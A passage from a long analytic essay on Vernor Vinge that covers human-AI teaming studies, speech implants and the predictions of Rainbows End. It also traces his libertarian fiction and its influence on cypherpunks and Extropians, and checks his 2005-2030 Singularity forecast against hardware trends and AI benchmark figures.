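To see how common synergy is, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, they kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effects. They expressed each effect as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the teams beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07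 to 0.39).

The results behind the average follow a pattern much like the one in chess. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Teams did worse than the better partner alone at choosing between fixed options. They did somewhat better at creating things such as text or images, although that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

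There is good evidence that augmentation makes people more capable. But IA can only be the faster way to reach superhuman intelligence if people keep adding something to what the best machine can do alone, and that seems to become harder as machines improve.

The experiments may underrate what practised teams can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that the typical one gave people a single session, about 30 attempts and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten studies included such feedback. When people saw the AI's explanations without feedback, the team scored 0.31 below the better partner. With both, it scored 0.30 above, though the uncertainty is wide enough to include no gain. No study had compared groups with and without feedback, so something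 else about those experiments may explain the difference. Still, it makes sense that people must learn when a machine is wrong before they can correct it, and the freestyle players had time to learn this.

Most of those studies predate the widespread use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with 420 papers on generative systems and got a similar result. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53 and worse than the better partner alone by 0.35, though only 171 of the 1,955 effects included the AI-alone score needed for the second figure. Results were better when people and machines did separate parts of the job. For the analysis, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The analysis also excludes work that has not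 passed peer review, which probably leaves out many tests of the newest models.

### Reading words from the brain

Vinge's other proposals required surgery. He thought a direct link to the brain might be feasible if it carried data slowly, because people can learn to use it even if the electrodes miss their ideal targets. "Even 100 bits per second", he wrote, would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus.

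Speech implants make it possible to check this figure. If a system can recognise N words, each word carries at most log₂ N bits, so the rate is at most

(words per minute / 60) × log₂ N.

In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, decoded the attempted speech of a woman paralysed by a stroke. The system produced 78 words a minute from a vocabulary of 1,024, which is at most 13 bits a second. A Stanford team reached 62 words a minute that year with a vocabulary of 125,000, or about 17.5 bits a second. Both systems got roughly one word in four wrong. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported over 97 per cent accuracy with the larger vocabulary, at about 32 words a minute, or 9 bits a second. The true rates are lower, because sentences are partly predictable.

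These rates are well short of the 100 bits a second that Vinge had asked for, but that was more than he needed, since ordinary speech at 150 words a minute carries only about 42 by the same measure. He was right that a slow link would be valuable, but neural networks, trained to interpret each person's signals, did much of the learning he had expected of the patient. The implants restore an ability lost to illness and do not yet give anyone a new one.

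His faster link would run in the other direction, into the brain through the optic nerve. He estimated that it might carry about a megabit a second, 10,000 times his figure for stroke patients. It would need "an enormous web of electrodes", placed with great precision, and would be far harder to build if the person also wanted to keep normal sight. He therefore suggested giving animal embryos access to simulated neural structures while their brains were forming, though he didn't expect the early experiments to amplify intelligence.

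In his near-future fiction, Vinge mostly put the computer's output on a contact lens. This is easier than surgically connecting a computer to the optic nerve, because a healthy eye already sends signals to that nerve.

### San Diego in 2025

He first described this world in the novella "Fast Times at Fairmont High" (2001). In the plot summary on Worlds Without End's *Fast Times at Fairmont High*, Juan Orozco and his 13-year-old friends are taking final exams at a San Diego junior high school, and for their off-line project they investigate something odd at Torrey Pines Park. Everyone wears contact lenses or glasses that change what they see, according to *Vinge's Fast Times*, a review on a mailing list. IEEE Spectrum's *Synthetic Serendipity* (2004), a story Vinge adapted from the novel he was writing, shows how this works. A boy on a path shrugs and twitches, and his wearable computer redraws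 the bushes as scaly tentacles and the nearby houses as timbered halls with pennants.

In *Rainbows End* (2006), large groups of people build and share these overlays. Two people on the same street may therefore see different surroundings, and fans of Terry Pratchett can all walk through the same imaginary street.

The main character, Robert Gu, was a famous poet and a cruel man before Alzheimer's disease destroyed his mind. Doctors have cured him and made him look young again, but he has lost his gift for poetry and doesn't know how to use wearable computers. He goes back to school at Fairmont High, in a class that mixes teenagers with old people who need retraining, including a former computer science professor. Juan and Gu's granddaughter Miri help him learn. He turns out to have a new talent for engineering, but neither the cure nor the computers restore his gift for poetry, which he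 wanted most.

Vinge includes faster kinds of amplification too. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, *Rainbows End* has "just-in-time training", which puts a skill straight into the brain, and "answer boards", where anyone can find experts for a project, including a bioweapon. Gu's daughter-in-law Alice, a Marine officer, eventually collapses after too much of the training.

In the novel, European and Japanese intelligence officers discover that someone has tested a way of making large numbers of people believe or want things on command. They ask Alfred Vaz, the head of India's foreign intelligence service, to help them find the culprit, not knowing that he is the culprit. Vaz believes that only this kind of control can stop people from using ever cheaper weapons to destroy the world. The trail leads to laboratories in San Diego, and to get inside, the officers hire an agent who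 appears as a cartoon rabbit.

Rabbit recruits other people, most of whom know only their own part of the plan. It tempts Gu by promising to restore his lost talent. Its abilities alarm its employers, who come to suspect it is an artificial mind, but Vinge never confirms this. In a world of networks and hired experts, Rabbit could be an AI, a person with very good tools or a team, and the characters have no easy way to tell.

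### The imagined 2025 and the real one

A novelist can include a device because it makes a good scene, so mistakes in *Rainbows End* matter less than mistakes in the essay would. But Vinge set the novel in a specific place and year, so readers can compare it with the reality.

Vinge was too optimistic about displays. Lemire (2015), a computer scientist who checked the novel's predictions on his blog, regretted that nothing like its augmented reality existed yet. Ten years later, Meta began selling glasses with a small display in one lens and a wristband that reads the wearer's muscle signals. The wristband is fairly close to the boy's shrug and twitch, but the display shows messages and directions and can't change how a street looks. Most people in 2025 still carried a phone, whereas the novel's characters regard even laptops as relics.

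Vinge did better on books. In the novel, a company digitises the library of the University of California, San Diego, by shredding the books, photographing the fragments and reassembling the pages with software. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, described how Anthropic had done something similar, buying millions of printed books, cutting off the bindings, scanning the pages and throwing the paper away. Vinge's version had looked like satire, because Google had begun scanning library books in 2004 without destroying them. Unlike the fictional company, which destroys a library's collection so that people can search all that knowledge, Anthropic destroyed copies it had bought and wanted the text for training language models.

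Lemire found the novel convincing on privacy and work. He noted that smartphones already tracked their owners' movements and services such as Uber and Amazon's Mechanical Turk let people earn small sums from small tasks.

The persuasion technology is the hardest item to judge. Vaz's method combines a biological infection with a signal that triggers the effect, and nothing like it exists. But ordinary conversation with a machine has proved persuasive enough to worry researchers. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models changed minds most when they made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The average shifts in opinion were modest and far from control. Still, anyone can buy access to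 a persuasive language model, whereas Vaz has to hide his research from the world's intelligence services.

Medicine has also lagged behind the novel. The newest Alzheimer's drugs slow the disease somewhat in its early stages, and no treatment restores a mind like Gu's.

Vinge's largest omission was the language model. When his characters need an expert, they ask other people, and at school they learn to search and to assemble a team. Apart from Rabbit, whose existence is a secret that frightens intelligence chiefs, nothing in their San Diego can hold a conversation on any subject, write an essay or explain a poem. By the real 2025, hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots for such things, including the kind of homework that Vinge's teenagers have to do using their lenses and the help of friends.

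## How libertarian was Vinge's fiction, and who took it up?

Several characters in Vinge's fiction take away freedom for the sake of safety. In *Rainbows End*, for example, Alfred Vaz plans to control people's minds so that they can't destroy the world. Vinge usually sided with these characters' opponents, which was noticed by libertarians, who want a state that does little beyond protecting people and their property. Anarcho-capitalists want no state at all and would leave even the police and courts to private firms. Vinge set stories in anarcho-capitalist societies and told interviewers that he found them attractive, though he doubted they would work everywhere.

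### Umpires and tinkers

In "Conquest by Default" (1968), aliens with superior technology arrive on Earth. They have no government, and official umpires oversee the breakup of any organisation that becomes too powerful. In a 1999 interview with Prometheus, the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, Vinge said he wanted a culture that would offend a tolerant twentieth-century liberal without being a dictatorship. He therefore made the aliens violent by custom, although they had everything they needed to live.

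An anarchy has to stop its strongest member from becoming a government. The umpires do this for the aliens, but something has to stop the umpires from taking over. Vinge suggested that aliens might treat umpiring as a religion, but admitted the device was "magic" and said he had found it implausible even when he wrote the story.

In *The Peace War* (1984), the Peace Authority rules because only it can make bobbles, the sealed spheres in which the characters of *Marooned in Realtime* later travel through time. It has enclosed armies and governments in bobbles, and for about fifty years it has suppressed any technology that might threaten it. Its leaders justify this by pointing to the wars they have prevented. The Tinkers, scattered makers of small but very advanced electronics, learn to make bobbles with far less power and use them to bring down the Authority.

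The plot resembles Vinge's later argument that laws couldn't prevent the Singularity, since the Authority's ban only drives research into hiding. But it is weak support for that argument, because Vinge chose the outcome, and even in the novel the ban holds for two generations. The argument can't have come from Vinge's politics, since he used a version of it in "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962 and told Prometheus that he didn't come across libertarians until around the 1980s.

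Some libertarian readers loved *The Peace War* until its last pages. Allison Parker, an Air Force officer who has spent the Authority's entire rule inside a bobble, helps to defeat it and then hopes to restore a government like that of the twentieth-century United States. In *Vinge explains The Peace War ending*, Vinge (1987) apologised for the disappointment and explained that Parker's opinions were those one would expect from someone who had barely met the people she was judging. He wanted to set out the usual arguments against anarcho-capitalism "and then step on them", but he answered them in a separate story, "The Ungoverned", which he thought was "maybe too polemical".

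In this letter, Vinge was explaining why *The Peace War* had ended without making the case for anarcho-capitalism. Reason's *FBI Spied on Libertarian Sci-Fi Author Vernor Vinge In 'Espionage' Case* (2025) instead describes the letter as an interview in which he said the novel was meant to make that case.

### Private police, and the debt to David Friedman

In "The Ungoverned" (1985), the government of New Mexico invades Kansas, which has no government. Wil Brierson, the detective of *Marooned in Realtime*, works for one of the private police firms that have to respond. The invaders also encounter householders who are much better armed than they expected.

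In such a society, people would subscribe to a protection agency much as they now buy insurance. Suppose Ann accuses Bob, who uses a different agency, of stealing something worth $1,000. The two agencies could fight, at a cost of perhaps $5,000 each, or pay $200 each for an arbitrator. Even if Ann's agency were certain to win, it would spend $5,000 to recover $1,000. Losing in arbitration would cost it less, only the $200 fee and the missing property. Agencies would therefore have good reason to agree on arbitrators in advance.

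The economist David Friedman set out this system in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973). It depends on fighting being expensive compared with what is at stake. If one agency became strong enough to win cheaply, or if the agencies formed a cartel, their customers would live under something very like a state. Friedman thought this unlikely if many agencies competed. He was less confident about defending against foreign invasion, which he called the hard problem. An army that defends a region protects everyone in it, including those who haven't paid, so each person is tempted to let others pay.

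In "The Ungoverned", Vinge took on the hard problem of how a region without a state could defend itself. Householders in the story buy their own weapons, and some have enough to threaten an army. This shows how a stateless region might survive one careless invader, but not why enough people would keep paying for such weapons in peacetime, or what would happen if the invader, New Mexico, came back better prepared. Vinge told Prometheus that he needed the invasion partly for the plot, because he expected a working anarcho-capitalist society to be "quite sedate".

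Vinge openly acknowledged Friedman's influence. In *Vernor Vinge's Acceptance Speech* (1987), which his editor Jim Baen read out when *Marooned in Realtime* won the Prometheus Award, he thanked Friedman for writing the book. In 1999 he recalled that, after he met some libertarians, their ideas preoccupied him for about six months, perhaps the only time an idea had done so. He called Friedman's book one of the keystones of that period. He had grown up among liberal academics and largely shared their views, but some things, such as compulsory union membership, had always bothered him.

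Not all of Vinge's political fiction drew on Friedman. "Conquest by Default" appeared five years before Friedman's book. Vinge may also have written "True Names" before reading Friedman, since he finished it in January 1980.

### The Prometheus Awards

Vinge had won the Prometheus Award four times before his lifetime achievement award, according to the Libertarian Futurist Society's *Vernor Vinge, Lifetime Achievement Award* (2014). The Prometheus Award is for science fiction that is at least nominally libertarian or that tries to "examine the meaning of freedom", according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prometheus Award*. The libertarian novelist L. Neil Smith founded it in 1979, and the society has run it since 1982.

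| Award year | Work | Award |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) | Best Novel |
| 2000 | *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) | Best Novel |
| 2004 | "The Ungoverned" (1985) | Hall of Fame |
| 2007 | "True Names" (1981) | Hall of Fame |
| 2014 | | Special award for lifetime achievement |

Only Poul Anderson, in 2001, had received the lifetime award before Vinge. *The Peace War* never won. In 1985, the year after it came out, the winner was "None of the Above", according to *40 Years of the Prometheus Award* (2019). The complaints about the ending may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence. "Conquest by Default" was a Hall of Fame finalist as late as 2019, File 770's *2019 Prometheus Novel and Hall of Fame Winners* (2019) reports, but it lost.

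These awards are strong evidence that libertarians valued Vinge's work, but weaker evidence of his own politics, because the society honours books for their themes. For example, its 2011 Hall of Fame winner was *Animal Farm*, by George Orwell, a socialist.

### A libertarian with doubts

Vinge's other statements show that he was a sincere but cautious libertarian. He told Prometheus that anarcho-capitalism was much more likely to work among people who had peace, advanced technology and enough wealth not to be "at the edge of death every day", and less plausible amid chaos or violence. This view fits awkwardly with "The Ungoverned", which is set in a Kansas still recovering from a social collapse.

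Readers argued online about whether *A Deepness in the Sky* had any libertarian content, but Vinge thought it did. He placed the traders in a libertarian tradition and made their enemies, the slave-owning Emergents, the opposite of everything libertarians stand for. Even the spiders' king can't raise taxes for a war without winning a popular vote.

But the novel also includes a rich, educated and peaceful human civilisation that collapses without any tyrant causing it. Its people understand free trade, and they have made their economy so efficient that it has no slack. A small breakdown can spread, as in a factory that keeps no spare parts. Vinge thought that special-interest groups had also used their freedom to win rules that protected them. He credited this idea to an economist whose name he couldn't remember, probably Mancur Olson. Pham Nuwen, the traders' leader, rescues the civilisation,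 perhaps saving billions of lives. Vinge pointed out that a perfect rescue would only put its people back on course for the same disaster, which he called "a very discouraging conclusion". He still believed that, if technology stopped advancing, a libertarian system would offer the best chance of a pleasant and stable future.

In *Rainbows End*, the threat to freedom comes from controls that the authorities have built into the hardware of the computers that nearly everyone wears. Vinge discussed the trend toward such controls with Reason's Mike Godwin in *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview that the magazine published in May 2007. He saw "an implacable government interest" in them, but he said that Hollywood, writers' unions and "temperance" groups of all kinds also wanted to use technology to make people behave.

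Vinge also took the argument for surveillance seriously. He told Godwin that terrorism might eventually threaten human survival, if technology let "anyone having a bad hair day" devastate a continent. If only one person in ten million would use such a weapon, there would be about 800 of them in a world of eight billion. Police who act only after a crime would be too late, and so would a private protection agency. Vinge gave this reasoning to his villain, Vaz, but didn't provide a libertarian answer to it.

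Vinge placed his hope in what he called a new kind of populism. He argued that governments have an interest in giving people at least "the illusion of freedom", because the economy depends on millions of them being happy and creative. As computer networks made those people better informed and better able to act together, the illusion might have to become more like real freedom than anything earlier societies had achieved. When Reason quoted this passage in 2025, it left out the words about illusion, which made a guarded prediction read as simple praise for free markets. Two talks on Vinge's own list, "Technology and New Populisms" (2010) and "The Disaster Stack" (2012), seem from their titles to return to these hopes and fears.

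The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) took an interest in Vinge in 1982. According to Reason, which obtained his file, agents suspected he might have been in contact with Karl Amatneek, a computer engineer under investigation for espionage. They also noted that Vinge had held a security clearance through a government contractor in the summer of 1981. In January 1983 they still hadn't established any relationship between the two men. The file is weak evidence of Vinge's politics, because Amatneek was active in a group that sent technical volunteers to Nicaragua under its socialist government, a cause that an admirer of Friedman was unlikely to support.

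### What anonymity gave the cypherpunks

Kelly reported in *Singular Visionary* (1995) that many internet veterans credited "True Names" with shaping their ideas about privacy and anonymity. Timothy May, a former Intel physicist and a founder of the cypherpunks, left the clearest record of this influence. He recalled in *"True Names," chat with Vinge, and Cypherpunks* (1994) that he found the story in 1986, in a photocopy that people were passing around. In *The crypto anarchist manifesto* (1988), May predicted that people would do business and negotiate contracts without ever knowing "the True Name, or legal identity, of the other".

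Vinge's hackers have characters and reputations under invented names, and they are safe only while nobody can connect those names to their real identities. May wanted to provide this protection with mathematics. In public-key cryptography, a person creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other under an invented name. The person signs messages with the secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public one. Because nobody else can forge the signatures, the person can build a reputation under the invented name over many years without the keys revealing who they are. To hide where a message came from, the sender passes it through several computers that remove the return address.

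In *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*, May wrote that such pseudonyms would protect people who held controversial opinions and allow trade that governments could neither tax nor regulate. The story gave him a picture of a society in which reputation could partly replace law. He made less of its warning about anonymity, which the Mailman uses to hide that he isn't human. A signature proves that two messages came from the same key, but not that the key's owner is honest or human.

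"True Names" was one influence among several. In *Vinge's True Email name* (1995), May listed Vinge with the cryptographer David Chaum and the novelists Orson Scott Card, Neal Stephenson and John Brunner. In the *Cyphernomicon*, his long guide to the movement, he named the novella and the novelist Ayn Rand as motivations for crypto anarchy. The other cypherpunks knew the story well enough that Hughes (1994), in *February meeting*, made it the theme of a gathering about pseudonyms in virtual worlds. May also borrowed an image from *The Peace War*, thinking of encryption as "bobbling" data inside a sphere that outsiders couldn't break. Vinge was amused when May told him about this.

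Vinge and May had met at a party north of San Francisco in July 1994. Russell Whitaker, a programmer, had already been forwarding Vinge some of the cypherpunks' messages, and Vinge wanted to hear more. May reported that Vinge was "generally pleased" with the part his story had played in inspiring the group. But Vinge never became a member, and when fans asked for his email address the following January, May pointed out that he could easily have joined the list if he had wanted to.

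May built on Vinge's politics of names, but after the party he told the list that he had "deep doubts" about Vinge's timetable for the Singularity. He thought talk of the Singularity could do harm, because gifted people who expected it within a few decades might not bother with dull work such as designing chips.

May also contributed to *True Names and the Opening of the Cyberspace Frontier* (2001), which reprinted the novella with essays by people who had learned from it or worked on similar problems. His essay, "True Nyms and Crypto Anarchy" (1996), is about keeping communication safe from governments and other eavesdroppers. Another contributor was Richard Stallman, the founder of the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software that users can study, change and share. His story "The Right to Read" is about a student who risks prison if he lends someone his computer, because his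 books are on it.

Vinge had a more formal connection with Stallman's Free Software Foundation than with the cypherpunks. Bruce Byfield, who interviewed him for the news site LWN.net in 2008, reported that Vinge had supported the foundation from its earliest days and had served several times on the jury for its awards. His support fits the fear behind *Rainbows End*, that people will carry computers that somebody else really controls. It doesn't make him more of a libertarian, since people with very different views of the state support free software.

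### The Extropians: hope without the fear?

Max More, a British-born philosopher, and T. O. Morrow published 50 copies of the first issue of the journal *Extropy* in 1988. According to *The Extropian Creed*, More felt that governments were holding back crucial research. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) described his followers as people who celebrated boundless growth and wanted to go beyond the limits of biology. They overlapped with the cypherpunks. In April 1994, Whitaker, who also forwarded messages to Vinge, invited "Extropians, cypherpunks, and other fellow travellers" to his house on the eve of the first Extropian conference (Whitaker, 1994, *Pre-Extro I conference party 29 April 94*).

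Max More read "True Names" in 1987 and *Marooned in Realtime* in 1989. In a tribute after Vinge's death, he recalled how much he had enjoyed the libertarian background of "The Ungoverned" and *The Peace War*. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, he named Vinge, Moravec, Minsky and several philosophers and scientists among those who had shaped his thinking. The goals he found most urgent were very long life, superintelligence and the ability to reshape oneself.

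These are Vinge's hopes, and More seems to have felt much less of Vinge's fear. He had some reason for this, since he and Hanson both disputed Vinge's claim about timing in the 1998 debate, and a slower change would leave more time to correct mistakes. But other Extropians did discuss the dangers, including Yudkowsky in his posts to their email list. A machine-written abstract of *Extropy*, which is only weak evidence of what the journal printed, mentions the risk of military instability after the Singularity. The proposed remedy was "nanarchy", in which independent machines would enforce a rule against aggression. These machines are very similar to the umpires of "Conquest by Default", and the idea has the same weakness, since nobody explains what would restrain the enforcers.

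Vinge also had contact with the Extropians. May found him curious about them in 1994, and in 1998 he joined the debate on their list. In a 1997 interview with the artist Natasha Vita-More, Max More's wife, he doubted that a crash government programme could bring about the Singularity any faster than "a myriad of independent researchers". Here, as in his libertarian stories, he assumed that many people working separately would outdo a central authority.

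Vinge differed from the Extropians most clearly over immortality. When Kelly asked about his dream in life, Vinge said he wanted "to be a whole lot smarter and live forever", but added that a precise description of this might sound like many people's idea of Hell. If a person kept growing, he said, by the end of time the original self would be like a thimble of dye in the Atlantic. Kelly objected that this sounded like birth, not death, and Vinge replied, "Yeah, but it's the end of Kevin Kelly".

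More was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, a company that freezes people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. As far as More knew, Vinge never arranged to be frozen. More was upset with himself for not pressing Vinge to do so, but accepted that Vinge had known about the option "and made his choice".

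## How has the forecast of 2005 to 2030 fared?

Several of Vinge's admirers accepted much of his picture but not his timetable. May had "deep doubts" about it, and More and Hanson both argued against it in 1998. Vinge's dates are easier to judge now that most of the period he named has passed.

### What Vinge forecast

Vinge gave two versions of the forecast in his 1993 essay. In the abstract, he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". He presented the essay on 30 March 1993, so that period ended in March 2023. In the body, he wrote that superhuman intelligence itself would arrive in the next thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave these dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years. Fixed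 dates make it possible to check the forecast, because the deadline can't keep moving.

The range of 2005 to 2030 ends almost eight years after the abstract's thirty-year limit. The abstract also predicts only that people will have the means to create a superhuman mind. Someone could argue that people already had the means in 2023, in neural networks and fast chips, and only needed to use more of them. Nobody can check this until someone builds such a mind, and even then it would be hard to tell how much depended on later inventions. On an ordinary reading, the abstract was wrong. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the month the thirty years ended, and according to Understanding AI, it could complete programming tasks that take a person about four minutes.

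The 2030 deadline has not passed. Vinge's word "surprised" suggests that he was highly confident rather than certain, so if the event he predicted has not happened by the end of 2030, he will have been wrong but not necessarily unreasonable.

### The hardware trend

Vinge based the forecast largely on computer hardware. At the 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware parity, the point at which a computer matches the brain's estimated processing power, was ten to forty years away. That put parity between 2002 and 2032, almost the same period that Vinge gave for the Singularity. But Vinge expected the software to take longer than the hardware, so his forecast depended on parity arriving early in that range. Moravec's own projection of 2010 left about twenty years for the software before 2030.

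The TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by their speed on a standard calculation, shows what happened next.

| Date | Fastest machine | Calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | CM-5, United States | 60 billion |
| June 2002 | Earth Simulator, Japan | 36 trillion |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner, United States | 1 quadrillion |
| November 2011 | K computer, Japan | 10.5 quadrillion |
| November 2024 | El Capitan, United States | 1.7 quintillion |

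Moravec estimated that the brain performs ten trillion calculations a second, and the Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, at the start of the workshop's range. Other estimates are much higher. In IEEE Spectrum's June 2008 special report on the Singularity, the science writer John Horgan used ten quadrillion and expected supercomputers to exceed that within a decade, which they did in about three years.

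A minority at the workshop suspected that the computers of 1992 were ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Between 1993 and 2024, the speed of the fastest computer increased about 29 million times, or seven and a half orders of magnitude. At the pace since 2008, closing the remaining gap of two and a half orders would take until about 2037. If the minority was right, computers will match the brain too late for Vinge's forecast, even though hardware improved much as he expected.

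Vinge wrote that the sign his forecast was failing would be hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s, as the design work became too complex. One measure, clock speed, did level off at about that time. Intel's first Pentium processors ran at up to 66 million cycles a second in 1993, and its fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion in 2004. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 billion, and only in short bursts.

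Clock speeds had stalled by 2006, which could have been mistaken for Vinge's sign. The main cause was heat, not the difficulty of design, and engineers responded by putting more processors on each chip. Total computing power kept growing, though more slowly. The speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled about every 13 months between 1993 and 2008, and about every 18 months from then until 2024. Some of this growth came from larger machines rather than better chips. AI developers lost little from the stall, because a neural network needs a vast number of simple calculations that many processors can do at the same time.

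### Vinge's own checks

Vinge had based his forecast of 2005 to 2030 largely on one trend, but by 2005 he had become more careful about method. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) advised an audience of computing professionals not to trust any extrapolation of a trend, "however sophisticated", and to prepare several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. Three of his four scenarios came from what can happen to exponential growth: it can collapse, level off, or continue long enough to produce humanity's successors. In the fourth, hardware keeps improving and governments use it to enforce the law everywhere.

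The best prediction in the talk was about software. As the Singularity approached, Vinge expected some very large projects to be beyond ordinary engineering, because the customers could not say exactly what they wanted. Programmers would instead evolve, train or teach the software. It would use enormous computing power, and it would be hard to tell where the waste came from. He asked whether anyone could trust such software with people's lives. This is a good description of large language models, twelve years before researchers at Google published the design on which most of them depend. Vinge pointed out that people had worked on training neural networks for a long time, but he saw that the hardware might finally be fast enough.

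In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk to the Long Now Foundation, Vinge (2007) still called the Singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. But he thought it plausible that the Singularity would not arrive because nobody would work out how to write the software.

In Vinge's "Age of Failed Dreams", software would remain a branch of engineering, and large projects would fail so badly that their owners would have to abandon them. A human air traffic controller occasionally lets two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once. After enough failures like this, customers would stop wanting faster chips that nobody could use properly. Manufacturers would slow down, and Moore's Law would fail even if physics still allowed progress. By 2040, old nerds in retirement homes would be asking where the Singularity was.

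Assuming that humanity had at least some chance of surviving the century, Vinge then imagined three long-term futures:

- In "A Return to MADness", nuclear powers again rely on mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters the other by threatening to annihilate it. Environmental stress makes war more likely, and civilisation may end in an afternoon.
- In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully, everyone becomes prosperous, and a long-lived humanity has thousands of years to catch up on the discoveries it missed.
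- In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down and survivors rebuild it, as in *A Deepness in the Sky*.

Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age. He thought self-sufficient settlements away from Earth would make people safer in both, so he wanted the cost of reaching orbit to fall at least tenfold. Nobody can test these futures yet, but the early symptoms of the Age of Failed Dreams can be compared with 2026. Developers now train their most powerful systems instead of engineering them line by line, and demand for advanced chips has soared.

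Vinge (2008) stood by his forecast of 2030, barring a catastrophe, in *Signs of the singularity*, his article for the IEEE Spectrum issue. The philosopher Nordmann (2008) had attacked the idea of taking exponential growth to its logical conclusion in *Singular Simplicity*. Vinge accepted that anyone who forecasts directly from trends risks embarrassment, and claimed only that the trends made a Singularity possible, which was a weaker claim than his date required.

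Vinge borrowed an image from Hanson to describe a sign to watch for. In it, the tasks that only people could do had once formed a continent, but by the end of the twentieth century machines had flooded so much of it that only an archipelago remained. Vinge suggested asking whether any of the islands were safe. This test is more useful than a date because observers can check it every year.

In a passage that Gizmodo reproduced, he also described the fastest version of the change, in which one experiment finally works and transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". Part of his evidence was the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the internet within minutes in 2003. Slammer shows how fast software can copy itself, but its copies were no more intelligent than the original.

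When friends asked Vinge in 2010 whether the Singularity was on schedule, he said it was and kept the same dates. He never moved them, so he at least avoided the habit Platt had complained about.

### Better than experts at particular tasks

The weakest reading of Vinge's forecast is that machines would surpass experts at particular tasks. They had done this in chess by 1997, and by 2026 they were doing it in work that had seemed much harder to automate.

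METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes about half the time. Understanding AI gives the following figures for programming tasks.

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

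The horizon became 180 times longer in 35 months, doubling in a little under five months on average. If that continued until the end of 2030, models could complete tasks that take a person about thirty working years. If each doubling took seven months, the figure would be about two years. This difference illustrates why Vinge warned against extrapolation. Half the attempts at these tasks fail, and a horizon for programming may not apply to work that is hard to check.

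According to *Is This the Singularity?*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The institute requires two years of scrutiny after publication before it pays. If the proof holds up, a machine will have solved a problem that the best human experts had tried and failed to solve.

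None of this meets Vinge's definition of superhuman intelligence, which has to be general.

### Better than people in general

Sam Altman and Elon Musk have claimed that the Singularity has already arrived or begun. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in the summer of 2026 with *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that neither had defined the word, and went through several definitions himself. He argued that people can still switch the machines off and have not merged with them, and that the future has not become unforeseeable. Machines also do not far surpass people at every intellectual activity, which Good's definition requires.

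Good's definition is the closest to Vinge's, and Marcus's position is well supported on this point. His remark about switching machines off is less relevant, since a superhuman mind could exist in a machine that people could still switch off.

Anthropic's own figures also suggest that machines are not yet generally superior to people, even in AI research. The company rates this work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI does everything without a human. At AL4, Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26 per cent of the work had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. None had reached AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work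 risks error.

The forecast can also be checked against what sceptics said in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 issue. The roboticist Rodney Brooks named four abilities that any generally intelligent machine would need: recognising objects like a two-year-old, using language like a four-year-old, handling things like a six-year-old and understanding people like an eight-year-old. Machines have clearly passed the language test. They remain much worse than a child at handling unfamiliar objects, a difficulty that Gordon Moore, of Moore's Law, also emphasised. Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing a machine for consciousness by asking it to describe a picture concisely, and thought no program came close to passing. Ordinary chatbots can now do this, but few people today would accept it as a test of consciousness.

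On the reading closest to what Vinge wrote, the event had not happened by late November 2026, just over four years before the forecast period ends. In Hanson's image, the sea has risen very quickly over a few islands, especially programming and mathematics, and much less over physical work.

Vinge also allowed for a Singularity in which humanity and its networks together become superhuman. In 2008 he admitted that this version would leave the most room for argument about whether it had happened. Someone could say that it already has, but a forecast deserves little credit if nobody can detect that it came true.

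### A runaway

The strongest reading of the forecast also requires the runaway progress that Vinge expected to follow. He spoke of a timescale of a month or two, or even a day or two. Nothing like that has happened, but AI may have begun to speed up its own development.

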